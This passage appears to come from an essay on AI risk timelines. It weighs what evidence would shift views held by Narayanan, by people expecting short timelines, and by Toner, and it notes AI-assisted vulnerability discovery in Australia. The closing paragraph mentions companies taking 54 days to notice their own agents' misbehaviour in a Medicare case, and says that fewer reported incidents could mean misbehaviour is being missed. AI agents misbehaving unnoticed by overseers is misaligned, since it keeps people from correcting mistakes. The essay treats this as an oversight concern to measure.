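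In October, Australian agencies successfully took down and patched several government websites after security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. It is unclear how much time agencies will have to respond in future. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now take about 10 hours, but it gives no basis for either figure. If the 10-hour figure is roughly right, an agency that checks its warnings once a day will often be too late.

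### Findings that would move each side

Narayanan has said in general terms what would change his view. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to AI researchers, he defended the idea that AI is a normal technology "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development, creates a break with the past. A clear sign of such a break would be expert reviewers accepting papers by AI agents in tests like those of Kirgis and colleagues, which the team intends to repeat. Another would be AI development continuing to accelerate from work on scores alone, since it would mean that agents' poor judgment was not holding progress back much. A third would be hospitals or power companies letting AI act without human approval within a few years, since he and Kapoor expect adoption to be slow.

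People who think there is little time should become less worried if several generations of more capable models keep failing those tests, and if pretraining loss goes back to falling at its earlier pace. They should also take notice if rival companies together hold back a profitable system, because Swoboda and colleagues doubt that competitors would cooperate when it matters most. A single company delaying one model would be much weaker evidence.

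Toner's buffer would look more useful if open models fell further behind the leading ones, or if defenders finished a large project within a year or two of a clear warning. It would look inadequate if that gap shrank to a few months, or if criminals began using a capability before operators of essential services had heard of it.

How long companies take to notice their own agents' misbehaviour should matter to everyone. In the Medicare case it was 54 days. If it fell to hours, people would have much better reason to expect to correct mistakes while they are small. A fall in reported incidents would be harder to interpret, because the agents might be behaving better or the companies might be missing more misbehaviour.
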